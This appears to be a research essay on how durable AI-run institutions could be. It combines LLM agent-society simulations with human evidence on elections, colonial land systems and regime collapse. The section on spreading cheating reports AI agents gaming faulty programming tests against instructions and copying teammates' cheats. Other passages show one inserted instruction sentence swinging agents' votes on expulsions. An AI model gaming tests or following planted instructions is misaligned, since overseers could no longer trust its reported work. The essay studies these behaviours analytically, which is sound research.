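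Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a working society could recover from a shock, which the study of the five towns did not. They gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on sustainable catches, then added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit. Successful runs fell from eight to five out of 15. In one successful run, the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less. GPT-4o societies could thus sometimes absorb a selfish member, but not reliably.

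The agents in GovSim could talk but not make binding laws. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added a legislature. Agents write laws as short computer programs, test them on a copy of the society, and vote on them by simple majority. The simulation then enforces any law that passes. Rehm contrasts this with an earlier simulation, Democracy-in-Silico, whose elections had no such effect. Laws can cap catches, impose fines, redistribute fish or expel a member. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves if it cannot cover a shortfall from savings.

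Rehm ran eight models five times each under every condition. When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the five agents needed 35, 30 of the 40 societies that could pass laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 21 of the 40 that could not. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. In the harshest condition, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, so the agents had to live on savings or reduce their numbers. Only one of the 40 societies with laws avoided starvation, compared with none without laws.

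These agents understood the problem well enough to propose expelling members, but they rarely voted for it. Across all conditions, only 1.6% of proposals passed when the test run named a victim. Rehm then tried three changes in the harshest condition. Starting the society with a reserve of 100 units raised successes from one to eleven, and all five agents survived in ten of those. Letting the agents reason longer also produced eleven successes, but every one involved removing members. Letting a dictator pass laws alone produced six, too few to rule out chance.

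Rehm's experiment suggests that circumstances might also decide the outcome. Majority rule seemed to help when fish were plentiful and was almost useless when they were not. A designer can choose a model and a voting rule and build up a reserve, but can't control how far the lake shrinks.

### Changes of a single sentence

Some of the most striking results come from adding one sentence to the agents' instructions. Piatti and colleagues told agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink the next month. This lengthened survival by four months on average. But the sentence included the exact sustainable amount, the most useful fact in the game, which many of the models could not reliably work out for themselves.

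Rehm found larger effects on a ballot about expelling a member. The law and the state of the lake stayed the same, and only a note at the end changed. In the harshest condition, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time without a note. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Another note stated that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, though the law provided for none of these. It reduced support for expelling someone else by 28 percentage points, whereas a statement that the expelled agent would not survive reduced it by 10 points. Agents reported an ethical concern on over 90% of ballots with each of these notes, so the notes seem to have changed what agents were prepared to do rather than whether they saw a moral problem.

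These results show that instructions can easily redirect current models. But a sentence about duty or self-interest sets an agent's goal, so the results do not show that minor details decide how AI societies turn out. Anyone who could add such a sentence to a governing system's instructions would have a great deal of power, and the change would be easy to overlook in a long document.

Rehm also found that agents approved an expulsion 8% of the time when the preview named a victim, but 55% when the law postponed the removal until a later crisis. Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. That seems too strong, because a law that may never remove anyone is milder than one that removes someone now. But hiding the victim did have a separate effect, since approval of the postponed law fell from 55% to 33% when the ballot truthfully named the agent it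 would remove. Showing voters the full program made them less willing to pass either version, but they still approved the postponed one 35% of the time, compared with 4% for the immediate one. Human legislators also find it easier to approve a cut that begins after the next election. Whoever designs the ballot for AI legislators would decide how much of this to allow.

The best tests of small design choices change the wording but keep the meaning. *Bias Cascade (2026)*, which tests how well simulated populations reproduce the results of research on people, replaced the instruction that assigned agents their roles with close paraphrases, and the quality of the simulation changed substantially. The choice of model also mattered, but the size of the population had no significant effect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits (2026)* changed the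 format of each agent's character description and ran every version 30 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Some formats led to significantly different rates of cooperation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations (2026)* suggests that such differences might grow because one agent's output becomes part of what the next agent reads.

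This is the strongest support for the view that small choices matter. It also casts some doubt on every other simulation, since a result obtained with one wording might not hold under a paraphrase. But a change in the rate of cooperation is much less drastic than the collapse of a government, and a town like the Claude one might survive considerable changes in wording. Researchers could test this by running it under twenty paraphrases of the same instructions, though 15-day simulations make that expensive.

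### Cheating that spreads

An early event can also decide what happens later. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem whose faulty test rejected every correct solution. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

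In most of the experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record was empty, far more agents cheated if they received one harmless-looking sentence stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Four of 68 agents cheated without the sentence, compared with 30 of 68 single agents who received it. The sentence accurately described the procedure, as any administrator might, but the agents seem to have taken it as permission.

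Cheating then spread by example. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. These networks started with one planted cheater, and no work was labelled as accepted. Even so, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

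The order of events mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before the system had accepted any cheating, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the warning came after an acceptance. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. This is a small case of path dependence, and agents running a benefits office could similarly pick up a bad habit from the first false claim accepted, which later corrections might only partly remove.

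But how far cheating spread depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An early accident could therefore strongly affect one design and have no effect on another under the same conditions. The cheating also didn't carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Four-fifths of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on a single model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments show that bad practice can spread between agents, but not how often it would begin in an office.

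### From ten agents to a country

Small simulations are useful for refuting general claims. One town that dies in four days disproves the claim that AI agents will always keep order, and one that lasts 15 days without a crime disproves the claim that they never can. Simulations can also reveal weaknesses to look for in larger systems, such as sensitivity to how a ballot describes a law. They are much less useful for estimating how likely an AI government would be to last.

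Population size is one reason small differences can decide the outcome in a simulated society. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a real society of agents needs members who have their own goals, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and are numerous enough, with lasting relations, to produce patterns that no individual explains. They conclude that no existing system has all four properties. In a town of ten, two arsonists are a fifth of the population, and four opponents can block any law. In a country of ten million people, individual oddities would largely cancel out. Ten million copies of one model would share many of the same oddities, so they might behave more like the town of ten.

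The short length of the experiments is a greater difficulty. Agents can write 32 constitutional articles in fifteen days, but they can't find out in that time which ones were mistakes. Human constitutions have to last through wars, depressions and changes of generation. The nearest equivalent for an AI government might be replacing its model with a newer version, and the researchers never changed the model during a run. They also did not intervene in their towns, whereas a real government would revise a system that performed badly and would probably have removed the Grok agents from office before they all died.

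Finally, the agents in these simulations governed only themselves. AI systems in office would govern people, who could refuse to pay taxes, vote for a party that promised to switch the system off, or learn which phrases get an application approved. The Claude town's 98% approval rate came from ten copies of one model, so it doesn't show how many people would have accepted the same laws.

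## How much small design choices have mattered in human institutions

The history of human institutions is a better guide than the simulated societies to whether small differences in rules fade or grow, because some human institutions have lasted for centuries and the simulations ran for days. Elections are the easiest place to begin, because anyone can count the same votes under several rules.

### One electorate, three winners

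Suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Under plurality rule, each person votes for one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins, so A wins with 40. In a runoff between the top two, C drops out and C's 25 supporters move to B, who beats A by 60 to 40. If officials compare the candidates in pairs, C beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, so C wins.

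The voters' preferences are the same in all three counts. A has the most first choices, but 60 voters rank A last and nobody ranks C last. Choosing between the rules means choosing what a vote should measure, which is a political question. But the rule decides the winner only because opinion is so evenly split. If 60 voters had put A first, A would have won all three counts.

### The power to order the votes

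The order of the pairwise votes makes no difference in this example, because C beats both rivals. Order decides the outcome when majority preferences run in a circle. Suppose three councillors are deciding how to spend a grant. They can build a park, a clinic or a school, or buy the same park from a more expensive contractor.

- Councillor 1 prefers the park, then the dearer park, the school and the clinic.
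- Councillor 2 prefers the school, then the clinic, the park and the dearer park.
- Councillor 3 prefers the clinic, then the park, the dearer park and the school.

The chair first calls a vote between the cheaper park and the clinic, and councillors 2 and 3 choose the clinic. Councillors 1 and 2 then choose the school over the clinic. Finally, councillors 1 and 3 choose the more expensive park over the school. The council therefore buys the more expensive park, though all three members prefer the cheaper one.

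The economist Gordon Tullock thought such circles would be confined to a small range of options. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, this prompted Richard McKelvey to prove in 1976 that, where circles exist, majority voting can lead anywhere. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a wide range of preferences. When options differ in more than one respect, as budgets for both police and schools do, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. Whoever draws up the agenda can therefore reach virtually any outcome, including, as McKelvey notes, outcomes that are worse for everybody.

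Real chairs have less power than this, partly because voters can look ahead. Councillor 2, who ranks the more expensive park last, could have voted for the clinic in the second round, and the clinic would then have beaten that park. Feld, Grofman and Miller also found, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, that a chair can lead a vote towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it. By their measure, a chair has less power when the "yolk" is smaller. The yolk is a central region that every line splitting the voters into two equal halves must touch.

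Voting on one issue at a time can prevent a chair from leading members in a circle through successive votes. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers legislatures that follow this rule. If how much members want to spend on the police does not depend on what the schools get, the middle position wins each vote and the chair cannot create a circle. An AI that only prepared a parliament's agenda would therefore have considerable power under some procedures and little under others.

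### A confusing ballot in Florida

Calculations like these assume that voters fill in their ballots correctly. To find out how rules affect real people, researchers look for natural experiments, in which similar people faced different rules because of chance or an arbitrary boundary.

For the presidential election of 2000, Theresa LePore, the election supervisor of Palm Beach County, Florida, reportedly wanted larger type on the ballot, so she spread the candidates over two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. Al Gore, the Democrat, was listed second on the left-hand page, but his hole was the third. The second hole was for Pat Buchanan, a minor candidate listed at the top of the right-hand page. *The Butterfly Did It*, a paper by Wand, Shotts and colleagues, concluded that this "butterfly ballot" led more than 2,000 Democrats to vote for Buchanan by mistake. George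 W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and with it the presidency.

The natural experiment was possible because the county's absentee voters had an ordinary ballot. Buchanan won 0.85% of the votes on election day but only 0.22% of the absentee votes. At the absentee rate, he would have received 854 election-day votes instead of 3,310. People choose to vote absentee, so those who do may differ from election-day voters. But if that explained the gap, other counties should have had one too, and no other Florida county had a statistically significant one.

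Wand and colleagues then examined individual ballots to find out who had made the mistakes. Of every 1,000 people who voted for the Democratic candidate for the Senate, 10.2 chose Buchanan on election day, compared with 1.7 among absentee voters. The difference of 8.5 per thousand, applied to the Senate candidate's 269,835 election-day votes, gives about 2,300 mistaken votes. Since nine in ten of the absentee voters in this group chose Gore, he probably lost at least 2,000 votes. The researchers had served as unpaid expert witnesses in a lawsuit over the ballot, but their figures are hard to explain otherwise, because real support for Buchanan would have had to be much more common among Democrats who voted at polling stations than among those who voted absentee.

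In the same election, a precinct in Jasper County, South Carolina, had trouble with a voting machine and counted 239 votes for Buchanan and one each for Bush and Gore. The national press paid little attention, because Bush won the state by 220,376 votes. How much a fault matters therefore depends heavily on how close the contest is.

The butterfly ballot very probably changed who became president, but the presidency remained stable. Gore conceded after the Supreme Court stopped a recount, and the next election took place on schedule. Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007, by contrast, led to more than a thousand deaths and a new power-sharing government. A design choice can have an enormous direct effect on who wins but little effect on stability, provided that the losers accept the result.

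### Landlords in India

Some rules may affect people long after they are abolished. When the British ruled India, they taxed farmland in three main ways. In some districts, a landlord owed the tax and could charge the peasants whatever he liked. In others, each cultivator had a written title to the land and paid the government directly. In the rest, the village paid as a body. Banerjee and Iyer (2005), in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, compared 166 districts after independence, when the taxes were gone and several states had formally abolished landlords. Wheat yields were 23% higher and infant mortality was 40% lower in the districts where landlords had not been responsible for the tax.

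To check whether these districts simply had better land, Banerjee and Iyer compared 35 districts chosen so that each landlord district bordered one without landlords. The difference remained. They also used the date of conquest, because districts that the British took over between 1820 and 1856 were much more likely to escape landlords, for reasons unrelated to their soil. Sir Thomas Munro, an administrator in Madras, had persuaded the East India Company's directors to deal directly with cultivators, and Holt Mackenzie, another official, had argued in 1819 for the rights of village bodies. After the rebellion of 1857, the British wanted the support of large landowners and restored landlords in Oudh, a province they had annexed in 1856. If the date of conquest affected later farming only through the land system, Banerjee and Iyer could use it to isolate the system's effect. Early conquest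 might have done harm in other ways, so they also controlled for the length of British rule.

A land system is a major design choice, but the reasons for choosing one could be slight. Munro and his opponents on the Madras Board of Revenue each claimed that their system would raise productivity, protect peasants and follow ancient custom. Neither side had much evidence, and Munro won partly because he travelled to London to argue his case.

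The size and cause of the legacy are less certain. Banerjee and Iyer found no sign that landlord districts were behind in colonial times, and the gap grew fastest between 1965 and 1980, when the government was investing heavily in the countryside. They suspect that old hostility between landlords and peasants made it harder for landlord districts to claim their share of the money. But Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, found that the districts without landlords were ahead before 1965 as well. The land system may have done its damage earlier, or those districts may always have had some other advantage. The result also depends on how one classifies the Central Provinces, where the British created a landlord class. Under a classification drawn from archival records, the difference in farming disappears.

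Later policy has removed part of the gap. In *The Colonial Legacy in India*, Iyer and Weir (2024) extended the data to 2011 and found no remaining difference in irrigation, which the government had promoted in places that lacked it. But the gap in fertiliser use more than doubled, even though the government subsidised fertiliser for everyone. Crop yields were still about 20% higher in districts without landlords, though the test based on date of conquest no longer gave a clear result for crops overall.

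### A disputed boundary in Peru

Spain's forced labour system in Peru allows a comparison by place rather than by date. From 1573 to 1812, the *mita* required over 200 indigenous communities within a boundary to send a seventh of their men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities outside the boundary were exempt.

In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared places on either side of the boundary of the mita, a colonial rule that forced communities to send men to work in the mines. If altitude, climate and population change gradually across a line while one rule changes abruptly, an abrupt difference in present-day living standards probably comes from the rule. Spanish officials chose districts by altitude and distance from the mines, and much of the boundary follows a steep mountain edge where other conditions also change abruptly.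 Dell therefore studied only a stretch in southern Peru where the two sides had the same altitude and ethnic make-up. Spanish records from just before the mita began in 1573 also showed no differences in tax or population there. By the time of the study, households inside the old boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside, and stunted growth among children was about six percentage points more common.

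Dell's explanation is that Spain kept large estates out of the mita districts so that they would not compete for labour. Elsewhere, estate owners had secure property and political connections, and they lobbied for roads that small farmers still use. Large landowners thus seem to have helped in Peru and done harm in India. These findings are compatible because Indian cultivators without a landlord often had a legal title, while Peruvian peasants without an estate owner had little protection from the state. Nobody could therefore have predicted the effect from the rule alone.

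The economic historians Abad and Maurer doubt that a clear boundary separated places subject to forced labour from exempt ones. In *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025), they argue that colonial provinces were too fluid for Dell to match them to modern districts. They traced 500 individual settlements and found those subject to forced labour scattered among exempt ones. In *The long shadow of history* (2025), they conclude that forced labour did grave harm, but that its effects had nearly vanished by the end of colonial rule. People had escaped it by moving, since migrants owed no service in their new communities. Some communities paid in silver instead, and others refused to send anyone. Dell disagrees with their interpretation.

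Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, found that a gap of around 30% persisted from 2001 to 2019. They used Dell's boundary, so their result cannot show whether that boundary is in the right place. They also found that the gap in poverty among the poorest households had closed, which they attribute to cash payments from the government. Those payments went to poor people nationwide, so a policy can offset a historical disadvantage without agreement on what caused it.

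Most research of this kind is also open to a more general criticism. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 200 districts provide much less evidence than 200 independent observations would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map, gave each town two unrelated random values that varied smoothly from place to place, and tested whether the two were connected. A common test found a "significant" connection 38% of the time, when the rate should have been about 5%. When they corrected for this problem in a leading result from each of 30 studies of historical legacies, only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level.

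Dell's study was one of the 30. Its main result originally had a 0.001 probability of arising by chance if the mita had no effect, but adding a simple geographical trend raised that probability to 0.321. Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any single study, because data this weak are compatible with a large lasting effect or with none. The Florida finding is much more secure because it compares two kinds of ballot in the same county.

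### How an early accident can last

Even if some of these legacies turn out to be weaker than they looked, a chance event could still have lasting effects through a general mechanism. The economist Brian Arthur argued in the 1980s that one technology can prevail over another just by getting ahead early, if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. This is a form of path dependence, which can be illustrated by drawing balls from an urn.

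An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws one at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

When the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so red's share is between 45% and 55% in only about 11% of urns. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads between 45 and 55 times about 73% of the time. The urn's results are more spread out because each draw makes another of the same color more likely, whereas chance differences in the coin tosses mostly cancel out.

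Early draws also affect the outcome much more than later ones. The first draw raises its colour's share from 50% to 67%, and that colour then has a 75% chance of being the majority in the long run. When the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the next draw changes the shares by only half a percentage point. If a thousand urns started out identical, each would settle near a steady share, but those shares would differ widely.

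The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is especially prone to this process because institutions are hard to set up, people organise their lives around them, and those who gain power from the rules can use it to protect those rules. British India had some of these features. Banerjee and Iyer report that a landlord system was hard to change once it existed, and that new provinces often copied their neighbours. Berar copied Bombay's system, for example, and Punjab copied that of the North-West Provinces.

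Governments can reverse their choices, whereas nobody ever removes a ball from the urn. How easily a government can reverse a choice is itself a design choice. In Bengal, the British fixed the landlords' payments permanently in 1793, and the landlords stayed. In Madras, the first village landlords held leases that expired, which let Munro's supporters replace them after 1820. An expiring licence for an AI system would likewise make the system easier to replace.

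### The same rules with different results

Argentina's history suggests that countries with similar constitutions can develop very differently. In 1853 it adopted a constitution modelled closely on that of the United States, with a president, two legislative chambers, a supreme court and self-governing provinces. The Argentine army overthrew an elected president in 1930 and removed five more governments by 1976. The comparison is imperfect because the two constitutions were not identical. Argentina's central government, for instance, had wider powers to take over a province.

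In 1970 Italy set up elected governments in fifteen regions, with much the same structure and powers in each. Robert Putnam and his colleagues studied them, along with five older regional governments, for about twenty years. They measured how promptly each government passed its budget, how many day-care centres it opened and how well its officials answered enquiries. Northern governments mostly did much better than southern ones. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), Putnam argued that the difference came from civic habits, such as joining associations and reading newspapers, which predicted good government better than wealth did. He traced these habits to the self-governing cities of the Middle Ages.

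Putnam's history has the same weakness as other long-run studies. As Conley and Kelly point out, Italian statistics tend to vary strongly from north to south, so it is hard to tell which of the many differences between the regions matters. Civic habits may also be a product of earlier rules. *The Long-Term Effects of Colonial Land Tenure* (2025) reports that households in India's former landlord districts have narrower social networks, belong to fewer community organisations and are less inclined to solve shared problems together. If the landlord system caused this, some of what looks like culture results from an older design choice. The Italian evidence is still strong evidence against the more modest claim that a government can expect good results from copying a successful region's rules.

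Wealth seems to matter even more for a democracy's survival. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Thailand, where the army seized power in 2006, appears to be an exception. The pattern is still striking because rich democracies have such varied voting systems, and some have presidents while others have prime ministers.

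Presidential democracies have fallen more often than parliamentary ones, but José Antonio Cheibub argued in 2007 that the cause was a history of military rule rather than the type of constitution. Presidential constitutions are common in countries that had military rule before, and armies that have governed once are more likely to do so again.

### When details matter most

Much of this conflicting evidence can be reconciled if wealth and habits determine how large a mistake an institution can survive, while rules determine many of the results within that limit. Florida's ballot mattered because the vote was nearly tied, and the country could withstand the error. A poorer state with a restless army might not survive the same dispute. In the simulated fisheries, luck similarly mattered most for societies already close to collapse.

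A small design choice matters more when a government makes it early and other people then build on it, as officials in India did when they copied a neighboring province's land system. It matters less when someone has both the authority and a reason to change it. The strongest evidence is that small choices affect who wins and who benefits. There is much less evidence that they alone bring down an otherwise secure institution.

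This record comes from offices that differed from one another, whereas software would let a government install one design everywhere on the same day. Suppose a country has 1,000 benefits offices and any design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If each office has its own design, about ten will have a flaw, and more than thirty would be very unlikely. If all the offices share one design, there is a 99% chance that none has a flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed offices is ten in both cases, but when designs differ, the failing offices can get help from about 990 working ones, which would not exist if a shared design failed.

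A single design would also make some flaws harder to find. Researchers could identify the problem in Palm Beach because 66 other counties, and the county's own absentee voters, had different ballots. If every voter in Florida had used the butterfly ballot and made mistakes at the same rate, over 35,000 votes might have gone to the wrong candidate, and researchers would have had only earlier elections and other states for comparison. But once somebody finds a fault in shared software, one correction can reach every office within hours. A government could keep both the comparison and the fast correction by giving a different design to some offices chosen at random, though it would have to explain to citizens why their neighbours' claims went through another system.

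The Italian evidence may also apply less well to AI. Italy's regions had the same rules but hired their own officials, who brought local habits to work. Copying an AI system into every office would copy the officials as well as the rules, so design might explain more of the difference between good and bad government than it has in the past. The citizens would still differ, so an office that relied on complaints to find its mistakes would work better where people were used to complaining and expected an answer.

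## Why human regimes have fallen, and which causes AI would remove

A government could copy an excellent design into every office and still fall within a generation, because wars, coups and the deaths of leaders have ended many regimes whose offices worked well enough. Political scientists have counted how often these events happen, and their counts give some idea of how large a change AI would have to make before an institution could last far longer than human ones have.

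### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions do not outlive the people who wrote them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They lasted 17 years on average. Half ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. In the same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, half had ended by age 19. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

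Losing half of regimes in 18 years is equivalent to a risk of about 3.8% a year. An institution would need a yearly risk about 55,000 times smaller to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could make this feasible, but AI would have to remove almost every cause of failure, not just the most common ones.

Ease of amendment was one of the factors most strongly linked to how long a constitution lasted. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment rules to estimate how likely it was to be amended in a given year. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder. Constitutions that let a court review laws had about a 43% lower risk of ending. A coup roughly doubled the risk, and defeat in war raised it by about half.

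Their explanation starts with a president who wants more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he scrapped it in 1937. In 1997, Brazil's legislature amended the 1988 constitution to let a sitting president run again, and that constitution is still in force. A flexible constitution can therefore survive because an ambitious president can get what he wants without replacing it, though what he wants isn't always good for the country.

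The result also depends partly on how the researchers count. They treat a constitution as surviving any change made under its own amendment rules, however large. South Korea remade its whole constitution for each of its six republics, but did so by formal amendment. Amendments rarely change this much, though. Across the 92 features the researchers recorded, the texts before and after a year of amendments correlate at 0.98, compared with 0.53 for an old constitution and its replacement.

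Norway's constitution is the best example of survival through many small changes. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that only 14 of more than 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, and that Norway's, which dates from 1814, is the second oldest still in force. Norwegians have amended it 316 times. They turned a monarchy with a property qualification for voters into a parliamentary democracy, and in 1851 they repealed a ban on Jews entering the country. The United States constitution, the oldest still in force, is much harder to amend, but courts have reinterpreted it extensively.

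These figures are only a rough guide to how long regimes last, because only about half of new constitutions come into force within three years of a change of regime. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule, while Colombia changed regime several times under a single constitution.

### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, elections and other regular handovers. He could establish what happened to 303 of the 316.

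| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal of a leader by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. A coup often leaves the regime in place. For example, Leonid Brezhnev and his allies ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Communist Party ruled for another 27 years.

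An AI government immune to coups could still fall in other ways. A regime that faces four independent dangers, each with a 1% chance per year of ending it, will last about 25 years on average. Removing one danger raises the average to 33 years, and removing three raises it to 100. By the same arithmetic, even a technology that abolished coups, which account for two-thirds of the falls in Svolik's table, would only triple the average time before a ruler fell.

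Real dangers are not independent, because a lost war can cause a coup and a coup can prompt an invasion. Removing one cause could therefore help more than this arithmetic suggests. It could also help less, if opponents who could no longer stage a coup turned to assassination or asked a foreign army for help.

### Foreign intervention

*AGI and Lock-in* divides past causes of instability into foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological change, and internal rebellion. Its examples of foreign intervention include the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when Spanish invaders and their native allies destroyed it.

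The 5% in Svolik's table probably understates this danger, because his data begin in 1946. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that states have rarely disappeared since 1945. The table also records only immediate causes, so it misses some foreign causes behind them. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost the Falklands War to Britain in June 1982, and his fellow officers forced him out within days. They would have had much less reason to do so if he had won.

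AI does not remove foreign enemies as a cause of collapse. It might make a country's army stronger, but its rivals would have AI too, so an AI government with armed neighbours would still have to win or avoid wars. *AGI and Lock-in* sets this threat aside by assuming a world government, or something close to one. It points out that such a government has only recently become technically possible, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence that there will never be one. That is fair, but the assumption makes the longest forecasts depend on a political event that AI alone would not bring about.

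### Ageing and death

Caplan argues that tyrannies fail mainly at succession. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report his estimate that an unageing Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed. He fitted a statistical model to a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects their risk of losing power. He found that if leaders did not age, the most authoritarian ones would rule for about four years longer than their average of about 12. Few dictators die at home in bed, he said, because the people around them usually remove them first.

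If the yearly risk were constant, an increase from 12 to 16 years would mean that ageing accounts for about a quarter of that risk. A dictator who did not age would then face a risk of about 6% a year, and would have less than a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death in 1953 to the interview. Caplan's 80% requires a risk of about 0.3% a year. The two men therefore disagree by a factor of about 18 on how much more secure Stalin was than an ordinary dictator.

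There is some support for treating Stalin as exceptional. Sandberg himself says that a dictator's risk is highest at the start and falls as he gets rid of competitors. Svolik similarly distinguishes rulers whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", whose allies no longer can. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century, and Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke. Ageing is one of the few dangers left for such rulers, so an average over all dictators is a poor guide to them. They are also the dictators most likely to make a tyranny last.

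The political scientist Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. One explanation he considers is that dictators have become better at staying in power. If so, ageing matters more now than it did for most rulers in older data.

A ruler's death also rarely ends the regime at once. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in 2016 that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases where a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. But a ruler's death can still lead to change. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts since 1875, assuming that luck largely decides which succeed. They found in 2009 that a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Assassination is more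 disruptive than natural death, so natural deaths probably have a smaller effect.

The Soviet and Chinese successions fit this pattern, in which the regime survives but changes direction. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) accepts that Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping were more open to reform than their predecessors. But his book on the subject argues that they won through personal prestige, damaging information about their rivals and support from the army and police, not simply because their colleagues preferred their programmes. If Torigian is right, reform was partly a by-product of a fight for power, and a party that wanted a hardline leader might not have been able to ensure that it got one.

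Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that successors changed course because they had been exposed to freer countries. AI might also remove this cause. An AI official might study a rival country's factories without wanting to live there, provided that its values stayed fixed as it learned.

Death has also helped to correct errors in free countries. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that opinion in democracies changes continually because new generations replace old ones. Sandberg worries more about universities than dictatorships, since a professor who never aged might keep a chair forever, and he suggests term limits. A legislature of AI systems would need something similar, because its members would not die of old age.

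### Technological change

New technology can undermine a regime by changing which values spread. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of farming, which brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. It also cites the economist Jared Rubin, who found in 2014 that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Cities that were already restless might have been quicker to buy presses, so Rubin used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented his press, to isolate the effect of printing. The Catholic Church survived but lost its religious monopoly in much of northern Europe.

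Rulers can sometimes suppress a technology. Tokugawa Japan almost entirely gave up guns, but this lasted only until armed outsiders came. After the American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan took up guns again.

AI would probably make this danger worse at first by speeding up invention. Finnveden and colleagues, in *AGI and Lock-in*, expect the danger to disappear eventually, either because people will have invented everything important or because one power will be too dominant for any invention to help its rivals. They add that values would constrain AI systems less than they constrain people. An AI with egalitarian goals could run a strict military hierarchy if that was the best way to win, and still keep its goals. But if competition forced every society to organise itself in the same way, it might make little difference to the people living in those societies that their AI systems had kept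 different goals.

### Internal rebellion

Svolik traces coups to the lack of an independent authority that can enforce the bargain between a dictator and the allies the dictator needs. Without one, the allies' only real protection is the threat to remove the ruler. Secrecy adds to the danger, because an ally may mistake an innocent move for a threat and try to remove the ruler before it is carried out. Committees with regular meetings and fixed rules, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, reduce this danger by making it easier to see whether the ruler is keeping the bargain.

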